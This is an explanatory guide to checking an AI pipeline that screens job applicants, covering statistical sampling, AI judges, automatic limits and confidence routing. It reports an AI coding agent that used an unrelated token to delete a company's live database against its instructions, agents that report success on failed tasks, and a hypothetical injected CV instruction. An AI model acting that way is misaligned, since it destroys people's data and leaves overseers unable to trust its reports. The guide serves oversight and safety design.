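A recruiter who reads all 2,000 applications spends nearly all of her 100 hours on those the pipeline handled correctly. Sampling-based review means checking a chosen fraction of outputs, usually afterwards, to estimate the error rate and find faults. It can give the agency a usable estimate with about 15 hours of work a month, but most of the people the software wrongly rejected won't be in the sample.

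### Drawing and checking the sample

Before anyone opens a file, the agency has to write down what counts as an error. It could count every rejection of someone whose CV meets the requirements in the employer's job description. "A bad decision" would be too vague, because the recruiter's standard could shift from week to week. She can note smaller faults, such as a misread date, in a separate column that doesn't count towards the error rate but helps the owner see which of the five calls is failing.

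The agency also needs a complete list to draw the sample from. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the US regulator of company auditors, warns that auditors can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. If a PDF crashes the first call, the application may never reach the agency's database, so the owner should build the list from the inbox.

She gives every application a random number in a spreadsheet, sorts by that number and takes as many files as she needs from the top. Picking files by eye is not a substitute. The PCAOB standard accepts "haphazard" selection, but *7 CFR Part 43*, which sets US federal rules for sampling in inspections, calls it "generally insufficient to guarantee randomness". The stricter view suits the agency better, since a random draw takes only a minute and a tired recruiter choosing by eye might well skip hard-to-read two-column CVs.

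To limit automation bias, the recruiter should judge each application before she sees the score or the decision. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form showed people an AI judge's verdict and so nudged them towards it. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) describes a blind check of an AI pipeline that had classified 19,405 research publications, in which the reviewer saw the source text for a sample of 1,000 but not the AI's labels. After combining the measured accuracy of the pipeline's steps, the researchers multiplied one of its main counts by 0.415, a deliberately cautious correction that more than halved it.

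The owner needs to decide in advance what error rate she will tolerate and what she will do if the rate is higher. If she waits until she sees a result of 4%, she may find reasons to accept it. Her rule could be that above 3% the software stops sending rejections until she finds the cause. She should also decide how to treat files the recruiter couldn't check. The PCAOB's method is to count them as wrong and see whether that would change the conclusion.

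### How many files to check

Suppose a share *p* of the pipeline's decisions is wrong. A randomly chosen decision is right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The owner wants this probability to be no higher than some small value α, so that a faulty pipeline is unlikely to produce a clean sample by luck. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to α and taking logarithms gives:

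n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, the recruiter sets α to 0.05 and *p* to 0.01. The result is 298.1, so she has to check 299 files and find no errors. At three minutes a file, this takes about 15 hours, compared with 100 hours to read every file.

If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

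The figure of 299 is calculated for an unlimited number of applications. If the owner only wants to know about this month's 2,000, the recruiter can check slightly fewer, because each correctly decided file he or she removes makes the remaining ones a little more likely to be wrong. If exactly 20 of the 2,000 decisions are wrong, a random sample of 277 files will miss all of them just under 5% of the time. But if the owner wants to know how the pipeline will treat next month's applicants, the recruiter should still check 299.

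Both figures are correct only if the recruiter recognises every error she sees. If she catches 60% of errors, she will find errors in about 0.6% of files when the true rate is 1%. Putting 0.006 into the formula raises the sample from 299 to 498 files, which would take about 25 hours to review.

| Error rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Clean files needed if she detects every error | Clean files needed if she detects 60% |
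|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 (3 hours) | 99 (5 hours) |
| 2% | 149 (7 hours) | 249 (12 hours) |
| 1% | 299 (15 hours) | 498 (25 hours) |
| 0.5% | 598 (30 hours) | 998 (50 hours) |

A small sample is weak evidence that a system rarely makes mistakes. If the true error rate is 2%, a sample of 100 files will contain no errors about 13% of the time, and an owner could easily conclude that her software is flawless. By the statistical rule of three, finding no errors in 100 files means only that the error rate is probably below 3%. For a business that makes 2,000 automated decisions a month, that could still mean up to 60 wrong decisions.

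A plan that tolerates no errors is also very strict. A pipeline with an error rate of 0.5%, half what the owner allows, would produce 299 clean files only about 22% of the time. If the agency's pipeline is wrong in 2.5% of cases, as in the earlier estimate of 50 wrong answers a month, the recruiter would find seven or eight errors on average, and the pipeline would have practically no chance of passing.

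The owner can then estimate the rate instead. Seven errors in 299 files suggest a rate of 2.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 5%. This means between 20 and 100 people a month are getting the wrong answer. The range is wide, but before the sample she didn't know whether it was five people or 500. She also has seven cases to study, and if four of them are two-column CVs, she can start with that format.

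### Checking more where errors are likely

An applicant with a score of 64 is more likely to be on the wrong side of the cut-off than one with a score of 12. The recruiter can therefore split the applications into groups, or strata, and sample those near the cut-off more heavily. Suppose 400 of the month's 2,000 applicants scored within ten points of the cut-off of 65. She checks 100 of those and 200 of the other 1,600, and finds eight errors near the cut-off and two elsewhere.

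It would be a mistake to divide ten errors by 300 files and report 3.3%, because she deliberately looked where errors are common. Each file near the cut-off represents four applications, and each of the others represents eight. The estimated number of wrong decisions is therefore:

8 × 4 + 2 × 8 = 48

That is 2.4% of the total. The warehouse applicant scored 58, so she would have had a 25% chance of being checked, compared with 15% in a simple sample of 300. The PCAOB standard recommends similar grouping, and under it auditors should examine every item for which they can't justify any sampling risk. The agency might do this for the few CVs from which the first call extracted hardly any text.

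Heavier sampling in the right place also catches more errors. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among the decisions that nobody reviewed. If *e* is the overall error rate, *b* the share of decisions reviewed and *R* the share of all errors that the review catches, that rate is:

e × (1 − R) / (1 − b)

In a purely random sample, a reviewer who recognises every error catches 5% of the errors by reading 5% of the files, so *R* equals *b* and the error rate among the rest stays at *e*. A good warning signal helps the reviewer catch more errors by reading the same number of files. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a signal that ranks hiring decisions by how strongly bias seems to have affected them. The 5% of decisions ranked highest included 55% of all harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a random selection. With a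 signal that good, the agency's recruiter would find 27 or 28 of the 50 wrong decisions by reading 100 files, instead of the two or three expected from a random sample. The error rate among the other 1,900 would fall from 2.5% to 1.2%.

The agency shouldn't count on results like that, because the ranking was built to find bias and may be useless for catching a garbled PDF. It also became much less effective after the top 1% of decisions, which included half of the harmed candidates. The next 4% added only five percentage points. A recruiter who read only the top of such a list would never learn about the faults that the ranking misses.

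*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to combine the two approaches. In its simplest method, a person reviews every decision in which the AI's confidence is below a threshold, plus a random spot check of the rest. When the spot check finds an error, the threshold rises sharply, so the person sees more cases. When the person finds an error below the threshold, the threshold falls slightly. Errors from the spot check count for more in the calculation, as in the weighted example above, because each one represents others that nobody saw.

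The method aims to keep the share of AI errors that escape review close to a chosen target, and the researchers proved that it does so however poor the confidence scores are. In tests on harmful chatbot answers, interview transcripts and data labels, the escape rate was generally close to the target, although two versions slightly overshot it on one set of harmful answers. All versions needed less human review than choosing cases at random.

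The guarantee is much weaker when errors are rare. The escape rate can differ from the target by up to (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors, where γ is the spot-check rate and η controls how far the threshold moves. If the agency sets both to 0.1 and has 50 errors a month, the gap could be up to 40 percentage points after one month and about three after a year. The harmful-answer tests had error rates of 21% and 30%, which gave the method many errors to learn from. For rare errors, Gibbs and colleagues propose a variant that limits wrong, unreviewed decisions as a share of *all* decisions. With the same settings, that share could exceed its target by at most one percentage point after the first month. Both guarantees assume that the human reviewer is always right.

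### Correcting for the reviewer's mistakes

A recruiter who misses errors makes the pipeline look better than it is, and one who objects to correct decisions makes it look worse. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical testing. Let *d* again be her detection rate, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she marks as wrong. The share of the sample that she marks as wrong, *a*, consists of real errors she caught and false alarms:

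a = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Solving this for the true error rate gives:

e = (a − f) / (d − f)

Suppose she marks nine of 300 files as wrong, which is 3%. If *d* is 60% and *f* is 1%, the corrected rate is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01), or 3.4%. She has probably caught six of about ten real errors and raised three false alarms. The missed errors and false alarms nearly cancel out, but the correction increases the uncertainty. Nine marked files in 300 are compatible with a rate of about 1.5% to 5.6% before correction, and of under 1% to nearly 8% after it.

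That range still assumes that *d* and *f* are known. If the agency measures *d* by hiding 20 known faults in her queue and she finds 12, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The agency would then need between about 370 and 830 clean files to rule out a 1% error rate.

The formula can even produce impossible answers. If she marked only two of the 300 files, the corrected rate would be below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction on an AI classifier that compared reviewers' comments, set any negative rate to zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of four corrected rates for one film catalogue were negative because the researchers had only three human-labelled examples of one of the two outcomes.

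For a firm of three, a second reader may be more useful than correcting the error rate with algebra. If the owner rereads the nine marked files, she can remove most of the false alarms in half an hour. She should mix in some files that the recruiter passed, without knowing which are which, because rereading only the apparent errors can lower the measured rate but not raise it.

### Stretching the sample with an AI judge

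The agency could have another AI model check every decision against the original CV and flag those that look wrong. Its flags would be cheap but unreliable, for reasons that belong with automatic checks. They can still make a human sample more precise through prediction-powered inference, a method set out by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It is closely related to the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used. The recruiter checks a small random sample, measures how far the AI judge's error rate is off in that sample, and subtracts the difference from the judge's rate on everything else:

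θ̂ = (1/N) Σ gᵢ − (1/n) Σ (gⱼ − hⱼ)

The first sum covers the *N* files that only the AI judge has seen, and the second covers the *n* files that the recruiter has checked too. The value of *g* is 1 if the judge flags a file and 0 if it doesn't, and *h* is the same for the recruiter's verdict. The 95% confidence interval is:

θ̂ ± 1.96 × √(σ²(g − h)/n + σ²(g)/N)

Here σ² stands for the variance of the quantity in brackets. Take a month in which the recruiter checks 200 files and finds five errors. The judge flagged all five and two correct decisions as well, so it overstated the rate by 2/200, or one percentage point. Among the other 1,800 files, it flagged 54, or 3%. The corrected estimate is 3% − 1% = 2%, give or take 1.6 points. The recruiter's sample alone would give 2.5%, give or take 2.2 points. She would have had to check about 370 files to be as precise without the judge, so it has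 saved her roughly eight and a half hours. (With only two disagreements in the sample, the interval is itself a rough figure.)

A less accurate judge would have made the estimate less precise than ignoring the judge altogether. Suppose it had caught four of the five errors, flagged seven correct decisions and flagged 5% of the remaining files. The estimate would again be 2%, but give or take 2.9 points. The judge would have been wrong about eight of the 200 files, compared with five for the pipeline it was checking. When errors are rare, an AI judge must be very accurate for its raw flags to help.

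A tuned version of the method avoids this problem. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes multiplying the judge's contribution by a factor λ, where a λ of zero leaves the judge out and a λ of one counts it in full. With a well-chosen λ, the result is no less precise than the human sample alone. For the poor judge, a λ of about one third would narrow the interval to roughly 1.9 points.

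The Rogan–Gladen formula also works for AI judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this use. But Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates in large samples, and it also performed better in their simulations.

The agency can't check a sample once and reuse the resulting correction forever. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges grade two models' answers to the same biology questions. One judge could barely tell right from wrong in one model's answers but did much better with the other's. Applying a correction measured on one model to both can rank them in the wrong order, with a confidence interval that makes the result look reliable. Fiedler works for the job site Indeed, but the tests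 used exam questions, not job applications. If the model provider replaces the model behind the agency's pipeline, the recruiter should check a fresh sample before anyone trusts the judge's corrected figures again.

### Stopping early and watching for drift

If the recruiter finds three errors in her first 20 files, she hardly needs to read another 279. But she can't stop whenever the result looks clear, because someone who keeps checking will eventually hit a lucky or unlucky run. Abraham Wald's sequential test, which factories have long used, solves this by fixing the stopping rules in advance. As Vasanthamani explains in *Statistical Quality Control*, a set of course notes, the inspector decides after each item whether to accept the batch, reject it or continue checking. On a chart of errors against items checked, two parallel sloping lines mark where to stop.

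Accendo Reliability, an engineering website, gives an example that would suit the agency. It treats an error rate of 1% as good and 5% as bad, and accepts a 5% risk of failing a good process and a 10% risk of passing a bad one. Working out the lines for these values gives:

- accept if errors ≤ 0.025 × files checked − 1.36
- reject if errors ≥ 0.025 × files checked + 1.75

If the recruiter finds no errors in the first 55 files, she can stop and accept the pipeline. If she finds one error, she has to check at least 95. If she finds a third error within the first 49 files, she stops and the pipeline fails. This takes a fraction of the time needed to check 299 files, but it only separates very good pipelines from quite bad ones. If the true error rate is 2.5%, the number of errors tends to rise parallel to the two lines, so she would check about 98 files on average, and the pipeline would be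 close to equally likely to pass or fail.

The owner also needs to know when the pipeline gets worse. She can plot each month's error rate on a control chart, with a warning limit three standard deviations above the usual rate. For a usual rate of 2.5% and 100 files a month, the limit is:

0.025 + 3 × √(0.025 × 0.975 / 100) ≈ 0.072

Eight or more errors would set off the warning. If a model update raised the error rate to 10%, she would have about a 79% chance of noticing in the first month. If the rate doubled to 5%, the chance would be 13%, or over 40% if she reviewed 300 files a month. A small firm can therefore expect to notice a sharp drop in quality quickly and a gradual one slowly. She could also check a few files every working day instead of all of them at the end of the month, which would take the same amount of work and reveal a sharp drop sooner.

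### What happens when organisations rely on samples

Auditors use the same formula as the agency, with looser targets. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large accounting firms about how they test their clients' internal controls. The firms typically planned for no errors and tolerated error rates of 5% to 10%, which leads to samples of 22 to 59 items. A sample of 59 would take the agency's recruiter three hours, but it could only rule out an error rate of 5% or more, and 5% is 100 wrong decisions a month. Auditors can accept that partly because the sample is one of several checks. The firms also sampled automated controls less often than manual ones. That makes sense for ordinary software, which treats identical cases identically, but an AI model that reads one CV correctly may still misread the next.

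The survey also shows how auditors can discount a bad result. Some firms let staff treat an error as an anomaly and leave it out of the estimate for the whole population, although one firm banned this. Two firms said that auditors could double the sample after finding a problem and accept the control if no more errors turned up. If the agency disregarded every error in its first 299 files and drew another 299, a pipeline with a 1% error rate would have nearly a 10% chance of passing, instead of 5%. It would be more honest to allow one error from the start, which requires 473 files to keep that chance at 5%.

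In acceptance sampling, a factory inspector checks a set number of items from a batch and rejects the batch if more than a permitted number are defective. *Attribute Sampling Plans* lists several published standards with ready-made tables. The agency could help its current applicants in a similar way, by holding its rejections until a sample from the batch had passed. However, small batches need proportionally larger samples. To show that fewer than 1% of a week's 500 decisions are wrong, the recruiter would have to check 225 of them, which adds up to 45 hours a month. Holding replies for a whole month would reduce the checking to 14 hours, but some applicants would wait weeks for an answer.

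Radiologists have sampled each other's work for years, with mixed results. In RADPEER, a programme of the American College of Radiology, a second doctor rereads a random share of scans. According to *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations*, the two readings typically differ in fewer than 10% of cases, and most differences don't matter clinically. Reviewing 5% of just five kinds of scan would take a skilled radiologist over 60 hours a year. The second doctor also knows whose work it is, which is awkward if it is the boss's, as it would be for a recruiter checking the owner's pipeline.

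Reviewers don't always finish their reviews, either. In *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, software chose 2,241 scans at random and radiologists reviewed 76% of them. Individual doctors completed between 26% and 100% of their reviews. If they skipped the difficult scans, the remaining sample was no longer random. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* reports that scoring individual doctors led them to under-report errors, and that they reported more after hospitals dropped the scores and discussed cases as a team. The American College of Radiology's *RADPEER* page now announces a replacement that includes this kind of team discussion, called "peer learning". This is a reason for the agency to treat errors as faults in the software rather than as evidence against whoever built it.

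The largest of these programmes checks food aid in the United States. State agencies review about 50,000 randomly chosen cases a year (US Department of Agriculture [USDA], 2023). Federal staff then review some of them again, and a statistical model combines both sets of results (USDA, *SNAP Quality Control*). Congress set the threshold for payment errors in advance at 6%. The national error rate in fiscal 2025 was 10.62% (USDA, 2026). States at or above the threshold must submit a plan to correct the causes, and most of them will also have to start paying part of the benefits, in many cases from October 2027.

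With money at stake, some states tried to lower their reported error rates without making their payments more accurate. USDA OIG, the department's inspector general, found that states had used consultants and "error review committees" to do this. USDA's *SNAP QC Update* gives an example of this bias, in which a state examined a sampled case more closely only if it contained an error. The agency's owner could unintentionally introduce the same bias by asking "are you sure?" only when the recruiter marks a decision as wrong.

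Households refused food aid are the equivalent of rejected applicants, and federal rules in eCFR's *§ 275.10 Scope and purpose* require states to sample them separately from households that receive aid. But the headline error rate does not cover refusals, according to APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026), so a state could meet the 6% threshold while wrongly turning people away. The agency would similarly miss wrongly rejected candidates if it judged its pipeline only by those it sends to employers.

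Meta samples decisions that are more like the agency's, since software makes many of them. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff relabel a sample of the posts the company has acted against on Facebook and Instagram. Two people may label the same post, with a third to break ties. By the middle of 2026, about 91% of the actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so about 8% to 9% were mistakes. For an earlier quarter, Meta had reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. That figure is much lower because it also counts the posts Meta never acted against, which are the majority. The agency should publish wrong rejections as a share of rejections, since a rejected person would want to know that figure.

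Meta's results also include two examples of drift. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful actions very briefly in late 2025. In the same quarter, the measured share of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, apparently because Meta had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work. If the agency's error rate jumps in the month a new recruiter takes over the sample, the owner should have both recruiters judge some of the same files before she blames the software.

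### What a sample misses

A wrongly rejected applicant has a 15% chance of being in a random sample of 299. If the recruiter recognises 60% of the errors she reviews, she has only a 9% chance of finding this one. The warehouse applicant would probably have to wait for someone else's CV to reveal the fault. The agency could then search the month's files for two-column PDFs, run them again and write to everyone affected, although employers may have filled some of the jobs by then. Most of the benefit of sampling goes to people who apply after the agency fixes the fault.

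A low overall error rate can also hide a high rate in one group. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 applicants use two-column CVs, and the pipeline wrongly rejects 20 of them and makes no other errors. The error rate is 1% overall but 20% for this group. A random sample of 299 would include about 15 such CVs and perhaps three of the errors, enough to raise suspicion if the recruiter records the layout. For smaller groups, she would need to draw a separate sample from each.

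Sampling is nearly useless against rare disasters. If the pipeline once sends an applicant an email containing somebody else's medical details, a sample of 299 has a 15% chance of including it, and by then the harm has already happened. To show that such an email occurs less than once in 10,000 applications, the recruiter would have to check about 30,000 files, which is 15 months of applications, without finding one. Preventing such disasters requires limits on what the software can send, since no sample of practical size will find them in time.

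Many hiring decisions also lack a clear right answer. The recruiter can open the PDF to check whether the applicant spent one year or six as a supervisor, but she can't check whether a candidate with a score of 63 would have done the job well, because the employer never met that candidate. Even radiologists struggle with this, although their patients often have later scans or operations that can help check a diagnosis. Äijö, Elgort and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard* that accurate and reliable error rates have been hard to obtain in radiology. Two of the agency's staff could judge the same 50 applications separately to see how often they agree. If they disagree on one in ten, an error rate of 1% means very little for judgements of quality, though it can still be meaningful for misread facts.

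An employer could provide better evidence by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants who scored below the cut-off. If some were excellent, the agency would learn that the cut-off of 65 was too high or that the scoring instruction was poor, which it can't learn by comparing files with CVs. Ten such interviews a month would take perhaps ten hours of employers' time, and employers pay the agency to save them that time.

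The lamp shop has an easier time because the order record and returns policy settle most refund requests, but it may receive too few requests for sampling to be worthwhile. At 60 requests a month, a sample of 299 would take five months to collect even if the owners checked every one. They would do better to read all 60 each month, which would take an hour or two at a minute or two each.

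## Automatic limits, automatic checks and the right to complain

By checking a sample, the agency can discover that its pipeline sent a wrong rejection, but by then the applicant has read it. Other safeguards take effect when the software acts, even if no one is monitoring it. The owner sets them up once and then rarely changes them.

### Limits that need nobody at the screen

The first safeguard is **narrow permissions**, because software can't misuse access it doesn't have. The agency's pipeline has to read applications, write to a database and send replies. It doesn't need to delete records or email employers. Online services usually grant access through a token, a string of characters that a program sends with each request, and many let the owner choose what each token allows. An instruction hidden in a CV to forward other people's files would fail if the software could open only one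 application at a time. But permissions can't stop a mistake within the software's normal work, such as the warehouse applicant's rejection, because the pipeline was supposed to send that kind of email.

**Caps** limit how much the software can do or spend in a given time. The agency answers about 67 applications a day, so a daily cap of 150 replies would stop a faulty loop that starts emailing everyone in the database. A spending cap on the AI account would keep the same loop from running up a large bill. If the lamp shop caps automatic refunds at 300 euros a day and the owners check the accounts daily, it can lose at most 300 euros in automatic refunds between checks. No sensible cap would catch slow damage, such as fifty wrong decisions a month, which is fewer than two a day.

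**Delays** suit steps that nobody can undo. If the agency had held every rejection until noon on the next working day, the email that went out at 11:02 on Sunday night would still have been in the queue on Monday morning. The delay only helps if someone checks the queue, because otherwise the same wrong email goes out 13 hours later.

The owner can often replace an irreversible step with a **reversible action**, such as archiving files instead of deleting them. The agency can't take back an email, but it can keep every rejected application open until the employer fills the job. If someone finds and corrects a wrong score before then, the applicant can still get an interview.

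**Alerts** send the owner a message when a number leaves its usual range. The agency could track its daily rejection rate and the share of CVs in which the second call finds no work experience. These alerts would catch a model update that suddenly garbles every two-column CV. They would miss a fault present from the start, because the usual range already includes it, and a single misread CV, because it hardly changes an average. An owner who gets alerts every day will also soon stop reading them.

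**Logs** don't prevent faults, but they let the agency trace a fault and find the other people it affected. For each application, the log should keep the original file, the output of every call, the model version and the final email. It should not rely on the AI's own account of what happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined AI agents that carried out tasks in personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signalled when they had finished, 75.8% of failures came with a report of success. The agency should therefore log the email company's delivery record as well as the model's statement that it sent the email.

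An **automatic shutdown** would protect applicants when nobody responds, for example because the owner is ill or on a long flight. The pipeline could stop sending rejections if an alert goes unanswered for four hours, or if nobody has recorded the latest sample by the agreed date. Trains have long had a similar device, which applies the brakes if the driver releases a pedal. The shutdown would not stop a fault that triggers no alert, or one that does all its damage in the first four hours, and an owner can defeat it by confirming every alert without looking.

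### How PocketOS lost its data

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He writes that the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login details.

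The agent looked for a token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage its web addresses, but the token also gave permission to delete data. The agent deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, with a single request that took nine seconds. The volume held the live database and its backups.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old, so he spent the day helping his customers rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the data by Sunday. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, for ABC News, that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in touch with Crane. Abdelwahab writes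 in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that the backups had looked unavailable after the deletion, but that Railway also keeps copies at another site.

A token that could only change web addresses would have prevented the loss. Crane complains that Railway offered no such token. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway didn't make it obvious which one to pick. Both may be right, because most of the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited to a workspace, project or environment, not to a type of action. A token created to change the live project's web addresses might therefore still have been able to delete its data.

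A delay would have reduced the loss to an inconvenience, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions that software requested through the API took effect immediately. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that the 48-hour period now applies to both.

The other safeguards would have done little, because a volume cap lets a single request through and nobody can respond to an alert in nine seconds. Written rules failed too. According to Crane, the agent's instructions forbade destructive commands that the user hadn't asked for. He concludes that such instructions are only advisory and that the services an agent connects to have to enforce the limits. The recruitment agency could apply this by using an email account that can't send to employers, which is a much stronger safeguard than an instruction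 never to email them.

### Deciding the clear cases and holding the rest

No limit on actions would have singled out the warehouse applicant, because her rejection looked like any other. The pipeline would have had to flag her case as doubtful. With confidence routing, the software decides the cases it is confident about and holds the rest for a person. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) describe a trade-off between coverage, the share of cases the software decides by itself, and risk, the error rate among those cases. A higher confidence threshold lowers coverage and should also lower risk.

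Suppose the agency's pipeline gets 50 of 2,000 decisions wrong, and the owner holds the 400 with the lowest confidence, so coverage is 80%. If low confidence is a good guide to errors, 40 of the 50 might be among those 400. The other ten would be among the 1,600 cases the pipeline decides, an error rate of about 0.6%. The recruiter reads the 400 held applications in 20 hours, and if she catches 60% of the errors, she corrects 24. At the same catch rate, she would need 100 hours to read all 2,000 and would correct 30 errors.

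If the pipeline's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the 400 held applications contain only ten errors, like any other 400. The error rate among decided cases stays at 2.5%, and the recruiter spends the same 20 hours and corrects six mistakes. *Trace2Policy* (2026) reports a similar case in a pipeline that ruled on appeals. The pipeline had "high" confidence in 72 of its 103 correct decisions and 23 of its 36 wrong ones. Letting it decide only the high-confidence cases would have reduced its error rate from 26% to 24%.

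A model's confidence scores can also rank cases well but be too high throughout. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. They were most overconfident on hard questions and somewhat underconfident on easy ones. An owner who trusted such scores would set her threshold too low, and the pipeline would decide many of the difficult applications that most needed a person.

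She can correct for this by using her monthly samples to see how often the pipeline is right at each level of confidence. She would have to do this for her own model, because models differ widely. In one test in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-5.2 was wrong in 2.2% of the verdicts it gave with at least 90% confidence, and GPT-4.1 in 22.2%. She also can't assume that an upgrade will help. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models and found that newer ones weren't always better calibrated and that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

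Asking a model how confident it is also leaves few thresholds to choose from. Sun and colleagues found that the answers ranked cases surprisingly well but took only 1 to 13 distinct values per test. If the agency's model answered "95%" for 1,700 applications and "90%" for the other 300, the owner could hold 300 applications but not 400. Combining the answers to ten separate questions usually gave more than 100 levels, but it took ten times as many calls and sometimes ranked the cases worse. A better score can let a system decide many more cases, though. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), a system that had to be right 95% of the time could decide almost no cases using the model's raw probability, but 42% of them using a calibrated score.

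In a chain of calls, the last call's confidence can't reflect a mistake in the first. The call that scored the warehouse applicant received only "one year as a supervisor", which is clear, so it could have had high confidence in its score of 58. The agency should hold an application if *any* of the calls has low confidence.

Someone must then have time to read what the pipeline holds. The share of cases held says nothing about what happens to them, as *READY or Not* (2026) points out. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the constraint in a simple formula:

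V × L ≤ C

Here *V* is the number of cases, *L* the time each needs and *C* the reviewer's available time. If a model update doubles the agency's held applications to 800, a recruiter with 20 hours has 90 seconds for each instead of three minutes. Naito would limit the number of cases that enter review instead of letting the time per case shrink. At the agency, the surplus applications would wait, so some applicants would get a slower answer. If the load keeps growing, extra staff only postpone the problem. At 30% growth a year, doubling the review capacity delays it by 2.6 years. Naito's argument is theoretical and concerns patent offices, courts and journals, but the agency is in a similar position because anyone can apply.

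### How reliable AI checkers are

An automated checker is a program or second AI model that tests a pipeline's outputs and can block or flag them. The measured performance of AI checkers varies widely and seems to depend heavily on the information they are given.

In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), an AI judge assessed whether reported software flaws matched the evidence of known ones, and agreed with two human experts on 48 of 50 findings. The judges in Li's *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) had the harder task of telling from the code alone whether AI agents had fixed a software problem. Li compared their verdicts with test results. For a typical agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the failed fixes, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66%. The tests can be wrong too, but allowing for doubtful results lowered the average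 rates by only a few percentage points.

Li also found that judges accepted failed fixes more often when they came from stronger agents. On the same tasks, the acceptance rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the better half of the agents than for the weaker half. So if the agency upgrades its pipeline, the pipeline may make fewer mistakes, but the checker could miss a larger share of them.

The agency's checker would probably do better with a narrow question, such as whether the CV supports "one year as a supervisor", than with a broad one, such as whether the rejection was fair. It would need the original PDF to answer. Ordinary code is enough for some checks, such as whether the address on the reply matches the one on the application.

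A checker is also useless if nothing happens when it finds a fault. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI ordering assistant for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, the automatic pass-or-fail check failed none, while human review confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the pass-or-fail check never used the notes and reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules. The study covers one company and deliberately difficult conversations, so the rates may not apply elsewhere, but any small firm could make the same mistake of leaving a checker's notes unused.

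### Why a second checker adds less than it seems to

AI judges tend to favour their own model's work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them. Every model, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Li found only mixed evidence of this preference among judges of web agents.

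The preference can affect job applicants directly. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants whose CVs were written by the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. Telling the model to ignore who wrote a CV, or adding votes from smaller models, reduced the preference by 17% to 63%. The models tested are now old, but if the agency's scoring call has such a preference, a checker that runs on the same model will probably share it.

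A checker from another company may also make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if different companies had built them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested language models against two "decision models", which return probabilities instead of text. The language models repeated 96% of one decision model's most confident errors, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Using one kind of judge first and passing its doubtful cases to the other saved money but added little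 accuracy.

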